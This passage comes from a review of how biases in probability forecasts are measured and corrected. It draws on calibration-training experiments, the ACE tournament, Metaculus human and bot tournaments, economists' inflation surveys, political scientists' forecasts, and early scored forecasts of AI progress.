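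Late answers can also mislead an analyst about the direction of the bias. Suppose a panel correctly gives each of 100 milestones a 50% chance of happening within five years, and the 50 that happen are spread evenly over that time. After one year, ten questions have resolved, all of them "yes", because a "no" can't arrive before the deadline. An analyst who updates on each answer immediately would conclude that the panel's forecasts are far too low. Waiting for every deadline avoids this error but lengthens the delay.

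### Forecasts made by language models

Language models can answer thousands of questions, so researchers can test corrections on much larger records. A given model's bias also stays the same between rounds unless its developers update it, but a new model's may differ.

Corrections fitted to one set of forecasts have carried over poorly to others. In 2025, *AIA Forecaster* found that Platt scaling improved its forecasts more than the other statistical corrections it tried. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied Platt scaling with the same slope, √3, to GPT-5.1's forecasts on 1,587 questions from two months. This worsened the Brier score by 1.7%, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The model and the questions had both changed, so the result doesn't show which was responsible. Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 improved the score by 6.6%.

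*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) fitted Platt scaling separately to different sets of questions and got very different results. On one set the best slope was 0.562 and the best intercept was −0.508, because the models leaned too far towards "yes". This correction turns a forecast of 70% into 49%, while extremizing would raise it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports a model that was overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on economic data. The paper's correction uses one slope for all questions but a separate intercept for each source.

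Correcting each subject separately leaves even fewer answers for estimating each correction. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) therefore mixes each group's own fit with a fit to all questions, giving the group's fit a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is the group's number of answers. A panel with ten resolved questions on robotics would get 17% of its robotics correction from those ten and the rest from the full record. This limits the noise, but if the bias on robotics differs from the overall bias, most of that difference remains uncorrected.

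An analyst with almost no known outcomes could use a method from *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* (2026), which forecasts the stock market. The paper fits Platt scaling only after at least 26 known outcomes, but it also tries a simpler correction that is available after four forecasts. This correction shifts all forecasts by the same amount in log-odds so that their average matches the event's long-run frequency. If past forecasts averaged 30% and the event happens half the time, a new forecast of 40% becomes 61%. The paper takes the long-run frequency from 35 years of market history, and questions about AI have no comparable record.

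## Experiments and tournaments: feedback, teams and the gains from correction

Updating a correction after every answer is one way to proceed when we don't know how much forecasters have corrected themselves. Psychologists have measured self-correction more directly by asking people hundreds of questions with known answers, showing them how well calibrated they were, and then asking hundreds more.

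### What people learn from a report on their calibration

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) describes one of the most intensive of these experiments. In each of 11 sessions, participants answered 200 general-knowledge questions, choosing between two answers and giving the probability that their choice was right. After each session they saw a graph of how often they had been right at each level of confidence, and spent five to ten minutes discussing it with the researchers. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment cut the training to three sessions and found the same pattern. Together, the two experiments had only 24 participants.

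If panels learn this way, the bias won't shrink by the same share every round. Suppose a first scorecard cuts a panel's bias from −20 points to −8, where it stays. The self-correction share λ is 0.6 in that round and zero afterwards. Someone who expects another 60% cut will add only 3.2 points to the next forecast, leaving it 4.8 points too low. Once the panel has stopped learning, the right correction is the whole remaining bias, which is 8 points here.

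Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, found a similar jump with real forecasts. Their participants gave probabilities for the results of 55 football games in each of four sessions, and some received a report on their calibration before each of the last three. The reports made people better calibrated and less prone to give probabilities that were too high. The improvement came in one step between the second and third sessions, after two reports. Other participants received reports on their resolution, meaning how well they told likely events from unlikely ones. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, note that this group didn't improve on any measure.

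Learning only the outcomes seems to help less. It had very little effect in Benson and Önkal's experiment. Fischer (1982), in *Scoring-rule feedback and the overconfidence syndrome in subjective probability forecasting*, asked students to predict the first-year grades of 40 other students and found that telling them the right answer after each prediction made no difference. However, *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices* (1995) reports that calibration improved even with outcome feedback alone. AI experts who follow the news mostly get this kind of feedback. They find out what happened, but nobody shows them how often their 20% forecasts came true, so they may be slower to correct themselves than a panel that receives scorecards.

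The learning in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments also carried over only partly to new tasks. Participants did modestly better on several related kinds of probability question and no better on two others. This matters for LEAP because its theme changes with every wave, and it gives reason to doubt that a scorecard about benchmarks will change a panel's forecasts about legislation. If the panel corrects itself only on benchmarks, the old correction could still be right for its forecasts about legislation.

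### Better calibrated or better informed

Stone and Opel tested whether feedback on people's confidence also makes them better at the task. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods, such as Medieval and Renaissance. After 100 slides, 29 students saw a graph of their calibration and got a few minutes of advice, mainly to avoid unjustified extreme probabilities. Another 30 heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and the remaining 25 did an unrelated task. Then everyone judged 100 new slides.

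Half the slides in each set were hard, meaning students in an earlier trial had often got them wrong. The table gives overconfidence in percentage points, calculated as average confidence minus the share of right answers.

| Training | Hard slides, before | Hard slides, after | Easy slides, before | Easy slides, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration graph | 18.8 | 10.6 | 4.2 | −2.2 |
| Art lecture | 17.6 | 18.4 | 4.1 | 11.2 |
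| None | 18.8 | 16.8 | 4.9 | 2.3 |

The graph reduced overconfidence by 8 points on the hard slides and 6 on the easy ones, so students seem to have followed the same advice everywhere. But the hard slides needed a cut of 19 points and the easy ones a cut of 4. In terms of λ, the same students with the same feedback removed 0.44 of their bias on hard questions and 1.5 times their bias on easy ones. Subtracting all the old overconfidence from their new answers would help slightly on the hard slides, changing an error of 10.6 points into one of −8.2. On the easy slides it would nearly triple the error, from −2.2 to −6.4. (The untrained group also improved by 2 or 3 points, so practice or the new slides may explain part of the change.)

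The lecture, by contrast, raised the share of right answers from 57% to 71% on hard slides and from 74% to 81% on easy ones. But on the easy slides, confidence rose about twice as much as accuracy, so the students became more overconfident.

The lecture still improved the Brier score on the hard slides more, from 0.287 to 0.233, compared with 0.293 to 0.259 for the graph. An analyst with perfect hindsight could remove the part of each score that comes from miscalibration, which would leave 0.144 after the lecture and 0.192 after the graph. A real analyst couldn't match this, because it requires fitting a separate correction to each student's 50 answers. But the comparison suggests that a calibration graph mostly does what an analyst could do later, while a lecture gives people knowledge that recalibration can't supply.

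It also means that a panel's bias can drift because its members learned about AI rather than about their own calibration. If they behave like the students on the easy slides, they will become more accurate but need less extremizing, or even a factor below 1. But knowledge had the opposite effect in an earlier experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, which Stone and Opel describe. People trained to tell European from American handwriting were right 71% of the time, compared with 51% for people without training, and were also better calibrated. The researchers thought the training had only made the questions easier, which usually reduces overconfidence, and hadn't made participants better at judging their own confidence.

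Stone and Opel tested their students within the same two-hour session, so their experiment can't show whether the effect lasts. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, followed 153 business students who made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. They found that less than half an hour of the app's more challenging training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved accuracy. They call the study exploratory, and its evidence comes from comparing matched students.

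### The intelligence community's tournament

The largest tests of training and correction come from the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament, which IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, ran for four years from 2011. University groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for geopolitical events. One group, led by Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and others, randomly assigned forecasters to get probability training or no training, and to work alone or in teams.

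Mellers and colleagues (2014) reported that both training and teamwork improved forecasts. Training taught people to look for comparable past events and to average several estimates, and teammates could share information and discuss their reasoning. The researchers also put the most accurate 2% of first-year forecasters into elite teams, which did better still. All three interventions improved resolution as well as calibration. In the four years of the tournament, training that took less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with no training.

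Statistical correction was still useful after the forecasters improved. According to Han and Budescu, Mellers and colleagues applied the extremizing formula with a 50% baseline to forecasts by more than 2,000 people and found that it improved the combined forecasts. The best extremizing factor was usually above 1 but sometimes below it.

How far above 1 the extremizing factor should be is much less certain. With a 50% baseline, the logit model's range of 1.16 to 3.92 for geopolitical forecasts would move an aggregate of 70% to between 73% and 97%.

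Han and Budescu report that when Baron and colleagues applied the same formula to the Mellers data, experts needed less extremizing than non-experts. The theory predicts this if each expert already has more of the relevant evidence, because the group then has less to add. It also predicts that teams will need less extremizing than people working alone, because teammates share what they know. An extremizing factor fitted to independent volunteers would therefore probably be too large for a panel whose members discuss their forecasts.

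Medians needed less extremizing than means, as expected from the argument about random errors in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. An extremizing factor fitted to means will therefore push LEAP's medians too far, even if the two groups of forecasters are otherwise alike.

### Correcting a poll until it beats a market

ACE researchers also tried corrections other than extremizing. Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 forecasters either to trade in a prediction market or to state probabilities in a poll, alone or in teams. Over two seasons and 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts.

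The researchers then applied three corrections to the polls. They gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better track records, and they recalibrated the result. With these corrections, the team polls beat the market. Polls had their biggest advantage early in long-running questions.

Weighting recent forecasts more heavily is one way to handle learning. Someone who forecast in January and never updated hasn't reacted to anything that happened since, so a simple average mixes current opinions with outdated ones. Recency weighting reduces the influence of the outdated ones without requiring an estimate of anyone's bias. It has no effect on a panel that answers in one short survey wave.

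Han and Budescu also describe a study in which Turner and colleagues compared several ways to recalibrate another group of ACE forecasts. The forecasts came from 1,401 volunteers on 176 questions about whether an event would happen by a certain date. The plain average had a Brier score of about 0.153. Recalibrating that average with the linear log-odds rule reduced the score to 0.120. Recalibrating each person's forecast first, then averaging the results in log-odds, reduced it to 0.112, about 27% below the plain average. This last method beat the plain average on 86% of the questions.

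Estimating a separate correction for each person improved the score only slightly more, to 0.110, and did worse than the shared correction on 131 of the 176 questions. Many volunteers had answered very few questions, sometimes only one, so the model based their individual corrections mostly on data from everyone else. A panel with a short record would have the same problem.

The shared correction multiplied each forecast's log-odds by 1.16, which extremized it slightly, and then subtracted 0.70. It moved a 70% forecast down to 57%, a 50% forecast to 33%, and a 30% forecast to 16%. Extremizing away from 50% alone would have raised the 70% forecast. The volunteers had given too much probability to change, and most of the events they were asked about didn't happen.

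### The same correction on other crowds

On 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, the theoretical extremizing factor, which approaches √3 for large groups, reduced the Brier score of the average log-odds from 0.116 to 0.111. This test weighted recent forecasts more heavily and used a baseline of 50%. The best factor chosen in hindsight, about 1.55, scored the same. Using a baseline of 36%, the share of questions that had resolved "yes", reduced the score further, to 0.106.

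Weighting by recency had a larger effect than the choice of factor. The average log-odds scored 0.130 without recency weighting. The weighting improved that score by 11%, and extremizing from 50% improved it by another 4%.

The ACE and Metaculus corrections can move a forecast in opposite directions. If everyone in a large group says 50%, the correction that Turner and colleagues fitted gives 33%, and the Metaculus rule with a 36% baseline gives 60%. Most events in both data sets didn't happen. The corrections differ because the ACE volunteers leaned too far toward "yes" and the Metaculus users, on average, did not. This is good evidence against borrowing a correction from another crowd, even one that answers similar questions.

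Anti-extremizing is also common outside geopolitics. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* found it in 18% to 73% of cases. Han and Budescu found many more cases when they fitted a separate factor to every inflation, growth and unemployment forecast in the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters from 2001 to 2017. For forecasts of next year's inflation, the median best factor was 0.63, which would turn 90% into 80% with a 50% baseline. A minority of forecasts needed very large factors, which pulled the mean above 1.

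These best-fitting factors use the outcomes, so Han and Budescu also ran an out-of-sample test. They estimated the best factor for the panel's average forecast in the most recent period with known outcomes, then applied it to the next forecasts at the same horizon. The table gives the change in average Brier score; negative values are improvements.

| Forecast for | Inflation | GDP growth | Unemployment |
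|---|---|---|---|
| Current year | −32% | −32% | −32% |
| Next year | −1% | +11% | +4% |
| The year after next | +33% | +48% | +16% |
| Five or six years ahead | +4% | +1% | +13% |

The correction improved 79% of individual current-year forecasts, but it mostly made forecasts worse at longer horizons. One likely reason is that the factor for forecasts two years ahead comes from forecasts at least two years old, and the economy and the panel's confidence may both have changed since. The data include the financial crisis, when the central bank had to lower the lowest growth rate on its form from 0% to −6%. A factor fitted to a year like that makes the panel's forecasts much less confident, which is too large a correction for the calmer years that follow.

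Han and Budescu also found that long-range forecasts of inflation and growth needed larger extremizing factors on average, which might be a reason to extremize such forecasts more. In their test, however, the previous period's factor was least useful for these forecasts. This is discouraging for questions about AI in 2030 or 2050, although biases may change at a different rate in AI panels than in economic surveys.

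### Picking the best bots

Metaculus's tournaments for AI forecasting programs, or bots, recently tested track-record weighting. Ten professional human forecasters (the "Pros") answer some of the same questions, so the organisers can compare the groups. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, describes the spring 2026 tournament, in which 173 bots took part. The organisers ranked the bots on questions the Pros didn't answer, picked the top ten, and combined their forecasts on the 99 questions that both groups answered.

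The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for what happened to the Pros' probability. Zero means the two groups did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the top ten bots scored −0.26 in the summer tournament and all 274 bots together scored −12.08. If the Pros gave 70% to an outcome that happened, typical gaps of these sizes would mean the top ten gave it 69.8% and the full group 62%.

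This is a much clearer gain than economists usually get from weighting, which makes sense because inflation forecasters are mostly professionals with similar records, while the bots range from elaborate research systems to simple programs. Dropping the weakest members of a group this varied is easier than working out precise weights for the strongest. The spring results support this view. The best bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, and results got worse beyond ten bots before levelling off at around fifty bots.

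The ranking among the best bots was much less reliable. In the spring tournament, the top ten had average scores from 13.2 to 18.9 on a scale that compares each bot with the others, and the uncertainty interval for each was about 8.5 points wide. Metaculus ranks bots by total score instead of average score, partly to reduce the effect of luck. One bot had an average good enough for the top five but came 41st because it had answered only 51 questions.

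Choosing on one set of questions and testing on another is an out-of-sample test, but both sets came from the same few months, so it tests whether skill carries over between questions and gives little evidence about whether skill lasts.

The Metaculus Cup, a separate competition with about fifty questions each season, provides some evidence on whether forecasters' success lasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that only two of the top ten humans in spring 2026 were also in the top ten partway through the summer. If 200 equally skilled people had entered both times, an average of 0.5 would have reached both top tens by chance. Two is more than that, so there was probably some lasting skill, but fifty questions are too few to identify it reliably.

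The gap between humans and bots changed even faster. In the second quarter of 2025 the bot team scored −20.03 against the Pros, meaning the Pros gave about 22% more probability to what happened. By spring 2026 the score was −1.25, a lead of about 1%, which was not statistically significant. Nine of the ten best individual forecasters were human that spring, but only six were in the summer. An analyst combining both groups with weights from mid-2025 would have given the bots far too little influence less than a year later. Those weights would have become outdated even if the Pros hadn't got worse, because the bots' makers kept switching to stronger models.

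Fixed corrections have the same problem within the bot tournaments. When Metaculus asked the makers of the spring bots what others should learn from their experience, they disagreed about whether extremizing helps.

### Whether the best factor stays the same over time

None of these studies reports how one group's best extremizing factor changed from year to year. Han and Budescu came closest by estimating a new factor for every quarter over 17 years. But they published averages for the whole period, so we can't tell whether the factor drifted steadily, jumped during the crisis, or varied by chance. They recommend something between a single permanent adjustment and constant re-estimation, because old parameters may become obsolete and new estimates are noisy.

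The other tests can't fill this gap, since they mixed old and new questions. Turner and colleagues set aside a random tenth of their questions at a time and fitted the correction to the rest, so it often used outcomes from after the forecasts it was correcting. This method shows that a correction carries over to other questions from the same period, but it can't detect a bias that changes over time. In the Metaculus test, the best factor and the 36% baseline came from all the questions.

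In the spring 2026 bot tournament, 33% of yes-or-no questions resolved "yes", close to the 36% in the earlier set of 899. With a factor of √3, replacing 36% with 33% would raise a corrected forecast of 60% to only 63%. This is weak evidence that the Metaculus baseline is stable, because the two sets contain different kinds of questions. It is no evidence about the factor, which depends on how cautious the forecasters are and how much evidence they share.

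The ACE data could answer the question more directly. Researchers could fit the factor separately for each of the tournament's four years, using only the people who stayed throughout. Including everyone would confuse learning with selection, because the organisers moved the best forecasters into elite teams after the first year. The laboratory results suggest looking especially closely at the period just after people first saw their scores, since a factor fitted to a whole year of forecasts could miss a sudden change.

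## Long-running surveys: biases that vanish before they can be used

To see how one group's bias changes over the years, researchers need a panel that has answered the same question for decades. Two American surveys of economists come closest. The Livingston Survey, which began in 1946, asks a wide range of economists for forecasts twice a year. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has run quarterly since 1968. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs both. It also keeps the official statistics as they stood in each quarter since 1965, so researchers can test how a correction would have performed using only the figures available at the time.

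### How the surveys got a bad name

In the 1970s, inflation rose much higher than the forecasters in either survey had expected. Economists were then testing the theory of rational expectations, under which people can be wrong but shouldn't keep being wrong in the same direction. Many regressed actual inflation on the forecasts, as an analyst does to remove bias. Unbiased forecasts should give an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, and these often didn't. In 1979 the economist Douglas Pearce reported that a simple statistical model using only past inflation predicted consumer prices better than the Livingston economists.

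The surveys' reputation suffered, and many researchers stopped using them. But if forecasters kept making the same mistake, anyone could have corrected it and sold a better forecast. Croushore (2006), in *An Evaluation of Inflation Forecasts from Surveys Using Real-Time Data*, tested whether such a correction would have improved the forecasts.

For the Livingston forecasts of 1971 to 1981, he found an intercept of 4.2 and a slope of 0.64, which adjusts a forecast of 6% to 8%. For 1971 to 2004, the same regression gives −0.6 and 1.10, which leaves 6% almost unchanged. Using the earlier line in the 1990s would have raised a 3% forecast to about 6%, when inflation averaged 2.2%.

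### A bias that averaged out

Croushore (2008) extended the record to 2006 in a revision under the same title. Over 36 years, the average error in the median forecast of inflation for the coming year was less than 0.02 percentage points in both surveys, because long runs of errors in opposite directions offset each other. Forecasts were too low in the 1970s and too high in the early 1980s, and in the 1990s the professional forecasts were too high again, by 0.7 points on average. Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma (2020), in *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, also found that survey forecasts of inflation and growth swing widely between optimism and pessimism, even among professionals.

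Both versions of Croushore's paper then simulate an analyst who re-estimates the bias before each survey and corrects the new forecast. The 2006 version fits an intercept and a slope, and the 2008 version fits only an intercept. The analyst estimates the bias from either the full history, the last ten years, or the last five years. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

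| Correction | Survey and period | None | Full history | Ten years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept and slope | Professional, 1978–2003 | 1.09 | 1.66 | 1.76 | 1.69 |
| Intercept and slope | Livingston, 1983–2002 | 0.94 | 1.56 | 1.62 | 1.47 |
| Intercept only | Professional, 1978–2006 | 1.08 | 1.44 | 1.35 | 1.24 |
| Intercept only | Livingston, 1983–2006 | 0.77 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.92 |

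Every correction made the forecasts worse, by 15% to 72%. With only an intercept, forgetting old errors faster did less harm, though none of the increases in error in the 2008 version was statistically significant. Croushore also tried correcting only when a statistical test found bias in the recent window, but the corrected forecasts were still 4% to 16% worse than the originals.

The delay explains part of this. An analyst correcting a one-year forecast can use only forecasts made at least five quarters ago, because later ones haven't resolved. The forecasts in a five-year window are therefore about 3.6 years old on average, and those in a ten-year window about six. Croushore thinks the errors came from economic changes that forecasters noticed only gradually. From 1996 the economy could grow faster without overheating, but forecasters didn't allow for this until 1999, so they kept expecting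 inflation to rise while it fell. Their errors then returned to near zero. But the ten-year test still showed bias in the professional survey until 2004, so an analyst who relied on it would have kept lowering the forecasts for about five years after the forecasters had adjusted.

Croushore concludes that these episodes of bias had nearly disappeared by the time anyone could identify them. This is slightly overstated for the 1990s, when the five-year test found bias for most of the decade. Corrections in the middle of that run probably helped, but the losses around the turning points outweighed the gains.

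### Which figure counts as the outcome

Measuring a bias also requires an agreed outcome, and official inflation figures change after publication. The government first put inflation in the year to early 1974 at 8.4%. Its estimate was 9.1% three months later, 7.2% in 1996 and 7.6% by 2005. A forecast of 8% was too low compared with the first figure but too high compared with the last.

In *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, Croushore tries three ways of handling data revisions, each based on a different assumption. The "continuously updated" approach assumes that each revision brings the figures closer to the truth, so it scores all past forecasts against the newest data. The "benchmark-consistent" approach assumes that the major overhauls, about every five years, change what the government is measuring. In 2013, for example, the government began counting intellectual property products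 as output, which no forecaster in 1971 could have anticipated. This approach therefore scores each forecast against the last figure published before the next overhaul. The "vintage-specific" approach assumes that first releases are comparable only with other first releases, so it scores every forecast against the first figure published.

To deal with instability, Croushore uses a test by Barbara Rossi and Tatevik Sekhposyan that looks for bias in each five- or ten-year stretch. Checking many stretches will turn up apparent bias by chance, so the test requires stronger evidence than usual. In one set of trials, the analyst corrects the forecast only when this test finds bias.

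Croushore applied these tests and corrections to the professional survey's forecasts of inflation over the next year, made between late 1980 and the end of 2018. He left out the pandemic, which nobody could have foreseen. Correcting every forecast by the full bias always made the forecasts less accurate. The table shows how the typical error changed when the analyst corrected forecasts only after the test had found bias.

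| Approach | Full bias, five-year window | Full bias, ten-year window | Half the bias, five-year window | Half the bias, ten-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuously updated | +8.0% | −1.0% | 0.0% | −2.1% |
| Benchmark-consistent | +4.5% | −4.2% | −2.9% | −5.7% |
| Vintage-specific | +3.4% | −5.1% | −3.3% | −6.0% |

The best result lowers the typical error by 6%, from 0.79 percentage points to 0.75. Its p-value is 0.15, so a difference at least that large would appear about 15% of the time even if the correction did nothing. Croushore tried 24 versions, of which 11 lowered the error and 12 raised it, and picking the best one afterwards exaggerates its benefit. The test covers 153 quarterly forecasts, but each one spans a year and shares most of that year with its neighbours, so they amount to only about 38 separate years. A real gain of 5% could easily go undetected in a record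 of that length, and no survey about AI will have one as long for decades.

These results also give an estimate of k, the share of the old bias worth carrying forward. When the analyst corrects every forecast by a fixed share of that bias, the mean squared error is a quadratic function of the share, so the errors at zero, one half and one determine the minimum. With five-year windows, the best share in hindsight was between 28% and 39%, depending on the approach, and would have cut the typical error by 2% to 5%. With ten-year windows, it was between −9% and 11%, which is close to no correction. A k of about 0.3 would mean that forecasters had removed about 70% of the measured bias if only their behaviour had changed, but noise in the estimates also lowers the best k, so they probably removed less.

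### Corporate profits

In a 2025 version of the same paper, Croushore applied the three approaches to current-quarter forecasts of corporate profits as a share of GDP from 1971 to 2023. With the continuously updated approach, subtracting the full bias raised the typical error by 39% with a five-year window and 33% with a ten-year one, both statistically significant increases. Subtracting half the bias raised it by around 10%. The vintage-specific approach raised the error least, by between 0% and 5%. By the same calculation, the best share of the bias to subtract is zero or less in each case. Croushore attributes the failure to dramatic changes in the bias over the period.

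The size of the bias also depended on which release of the profit figures was used to score the forecasts. Against an early release, the forecasts were too low by 0.05 percentage points on average, which could easily be chance. Against the latest revised figures, they were too low by 1.2 points on average, when the profit share itself ranged from about 4% to 12%.

When Croushore counted the latest figures as the outcome, a correction with a ten-year window cut the error by nearly 7%, a statistically significant gain. The gain may come from the government's later revisions to profits, if these tend to go one way, rather than from bias among the forecasters. A correction for one-sided revisions can last, since forecasters who aim at the early figures have no reason to adjust for them.

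### Where a correction did work

Capistrán and Timmermann got better results from the same professional survey with their bias-adjusted average, which fits an intercept and slope to the plain average of the forecasts. They estimated the adjustment from the first 30 quarterly forecasts, updated it as outcomes came in, and scored it on the following 77 quarters (74 for forecasts made a year ahead). The cautious variant succeeded on close to half of their 14 series, including consumer prices, industrial production, nominal GDP, home building, unemployment and the Treasury bill rate.

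Capistrán and Timmermann reported the following typical errors for inflation in a 2007 presentation. "Expanding" means the regression used all past data, and "rolling" means it used the last 30 quarters.

| Forecast horizon | Plain average | Adjusted, expanding | Adjusted, rolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter ahead | 0.903 | 0.899 | 0.881 |
| Four quarters ahead | 1.146 | 0.976 | 0.926 |

The gain was tiny one quarter ahead, but four quarters ahead it was 15% to 19% and statistically significant. Fitting separate weights to individual forecasters did much worse. One version, which forced the weights to add up to 1, had a typical error of 11.5 one quarter ahead.

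The same survey, variable and broad method gave a significant improvement in one study and none in the other. The slope doesn't explain the difference, because Croushore tried adding one and got much worse forecasts than with an intercept alone.

The dates are a more likely explanation. Capistrán and Timmermann use data from late 1979 to 2006, so their first 30 quarters end in early 1987. For much of that time forecasters were slow to accept that inflation had come down, and their forecasts were too high. This happened again in the 1990s, so an adjustment learned in the first period moved forecasts in the right direction in the second. Croushore's simulated analyst starts work on the professional survey in 1978, when past forecasts had mostly been too low, just before they became too high. None of these papers tests this explanation directly, though Croushore notes that the results are somewhat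 sensitive to the period. Running Croushore's corrections on Capistrán and Timmermann's dates would be an easy check.

The two studies also count success differently. For their 14 series, Capistrán and Timmermann compare errors without testing whether the differences could be due to chance. By that standard, 11 of Croushore's 24 inflation corrections also succeeded. Capistrán and Timmermann found that the adjustment tended to work for series whose forecasts turned out to be strongly biased over the whole period, including consumer prices and Treasury bill rates. That is reassuring about the method, but an analyst in 1987 could not have known which series those would be. Croushore also cites a 2023 study by Kenneth Eva and Fabian Winkler, which examined many more variables and couldn't improve on the forecasts.

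Smaller choices also matter, such as how many quarters to use and when to start. Hoornweg and Franses (2013) revisited Capistrán and Timmermann's attempt to beat the survey average and built an algorithm that revises these choices as new data arrive. They report that it gives lower and more consistent errors and helps keep researchers from choosing whichever settings happened to work.

### Learning, turnover and a calmer economy

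Much of the drop in forecast errors after 1981 came from the economy, because inflation had apparently become easier to predict. When Croushore repeated Pearce's comparison with the data available at the time, the professional survey had a typical error of 2.57 points for 1971 to 1981 and 1.61 for 1971 to 2006. A statistical model like Pearce's had errors of 2.81 and 1.74. Both errors fell by about 38%, and the survey stayed about 8% more accurate than the model. If the forecasters had become much more skilled, their lead over the model should have grown.

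The direction of the errors is better evidence that forecasters learn. Croushore describes a cycle in which forecasters do well, then get worse, then improve their models in response to their errors. This fits the simulations by Farmer and colleagues, in which rational forecasters stayed biased while they worked out how the economy had changed. Some forecasters may also have adjusted after reading studies that described them as biased, which would be an example of the Lucas critique.

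Turnover could produce the same pattern, if the people who expected inflation to rise in the late 1990s had left the survey by 2000. Capistrán and Timmermann found that inaccurate forecasters were hardly more likely to leave, which makes this less plausible, but they looked at the size of people's errors and not the direction. Croushore works with the survey's mean or median, so his data can't show whether turnover was responsible. The Philadelphia Fed gives each forecaster an identification number, so a researcher could check whether those who answered both before and after 1999 changed their own forecasts. But participation is so irregular that there might be only a handful of them.

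### Political scientists' forecasts, raw and corrected

Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, has a much shorter record, but it publishes corrected forecasts next to the raw ones. It regularly surveys hundreds of political scientists on the probability of events such as political violence over an election result. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little scored 69 resolved events that were clearly bad for democracy, drawn from four waves of the survey. The experts gave these events an average probability of 45%, but 22% happened, a bias of +23 points.

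The experts were too pessimistic in all four waves. The gap was widest in the latest, October 2024, when they gave events an average probability of 44% and only 11% happened. Subtracting the earlier bias from the October forecasts would have improved them, but a larger correction was needed. Each wave asked about different events, though, so a group whose forecasting habits stayed the same could still have a different bias each time. Little says the uncertainty is hard to calculate partly because events in the same election are closely related.

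Little corrects forecasts by taking the median probability for each of the 69 events and fitting a smooth curve for how often events with that median happened. The curve uses log-odds, but unlike the linear log-odds rule it can bend. It leaves very high forecasts almost unchanged but lowers 70% to 41% and 50% to 14%. Between 50% and 70%, this is equivalent to extremizing by a factor of about 1.7 away from a baseline of 93%.

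The correction lowers the median's Brier score from 0.17 to 0.10, but some of that gain is automatic because the curve and the scores come from the same 69 events. The large cuts to forecasts of 50% to 75% also depend mostly on the 13 events with medians in that range. About 15 of the 69 events happened in total, including one of the 40 with a median below 50% and 13 of the 16 above 75%, which leaves about one among those 13.

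Some evidence suggests that the bias could change. Experts who had answered ten or more surveys were less pessimistic and more accurate than those who had answered one or two. They may have learned, or the more pessimistic experts may have dropped out. Either way, a curve fitted to newcomers would overcorrect a panel of veterans. Specialists in American politics were the least pessimistic group, though they still overstated the risks by almost 20 points, so the bias also depends on the mix of specialists.

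Experts who rated the country's democracy lowest also made the most pessimistic forecasts, and the average rating has moved a lot since Little measured the bias. According to Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), it fell from 67 out of 100 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025, then recovered to 60 in July 2026. If the ratings fell because the experts' mood had soured, their forecasts might need a larger correction than before. But if democracy had really got worse, bad events would be more common and the old correction would be too large. By the July survey, 11 of the 37 possible signs of democratic erosion that the forecasting site Metaculus tracked for 2025 and 2026 had already happened (30%). The earlier record was 22%, but the two lists contain different events.

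Bright Line Watch still adjusted its experts' forecasts for excess pessimism in that survey, which 568 political scientists answered. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists the median and the corrected forecast for six questions, beside forecasts from Metaculus and AI systems. Readers who doubt the correction can use the raw median, and researchers can score both once the questions resolve. Six questions are too few to settle much, but Little also adjusted nine forecasts from November 2024 before their outcomes were known, and those would add to the out-of-sample test.

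## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

Scored forecasts about AI cover only a few years, while scored forecasts by economists cover decades. The AI forecasts come from separate projects, each with its own forecasters and questions. Their scores show the direction of the errors and, in a few cases, whether the same error recurred in the next round.

### Metaculus and the first contests

In 2019 a foundation commissioned Metaculus to run a tournament with prize money and 111 questions about AI progress, 69 of which had resolved by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked for bias by looking at where each outcome fell within the crowd's range. If a crowd is unbiased, about half the outcomes land above the middle of its range and half below, and that is roughly what he found for all the questions together. But the crowd had underestimated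 AI's benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and these errors offset each other.

Open Philanthropy (2023), the foundation that paid for the tournament, notes that a July 2021 check of 64 resolved AI questions had found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Lowering the crowd's forecasts on that basis would have made its benchmark forecasts less accurate.

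A Metaculus employee asked Prieto in the comments whether the benchmark bias would continue. Prieto was about 80% sure that the crowd had underestimated benchmarks so far, but he thought forecasters had probably learned from that mistake to some extent, as he had. He gave less weight to the errors on computing power. The largest came from a jump in the price of graphics chips, which he attributed to pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners, and neither was likely to last.

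Metaculus also offers a direct test of correction on AI questions, because it scored two versions of its crowd forecast on the AI questions that had resolved. The simple version was a median that favoured recent forecasts. The other also gave more weight to people with good track records and extremized the result. For numerical questions, the score is the average Brier score across all the yes-or-no questions contained in the numerical one, such as whether the answer will be below 10 or below 11, and lower scores are better.

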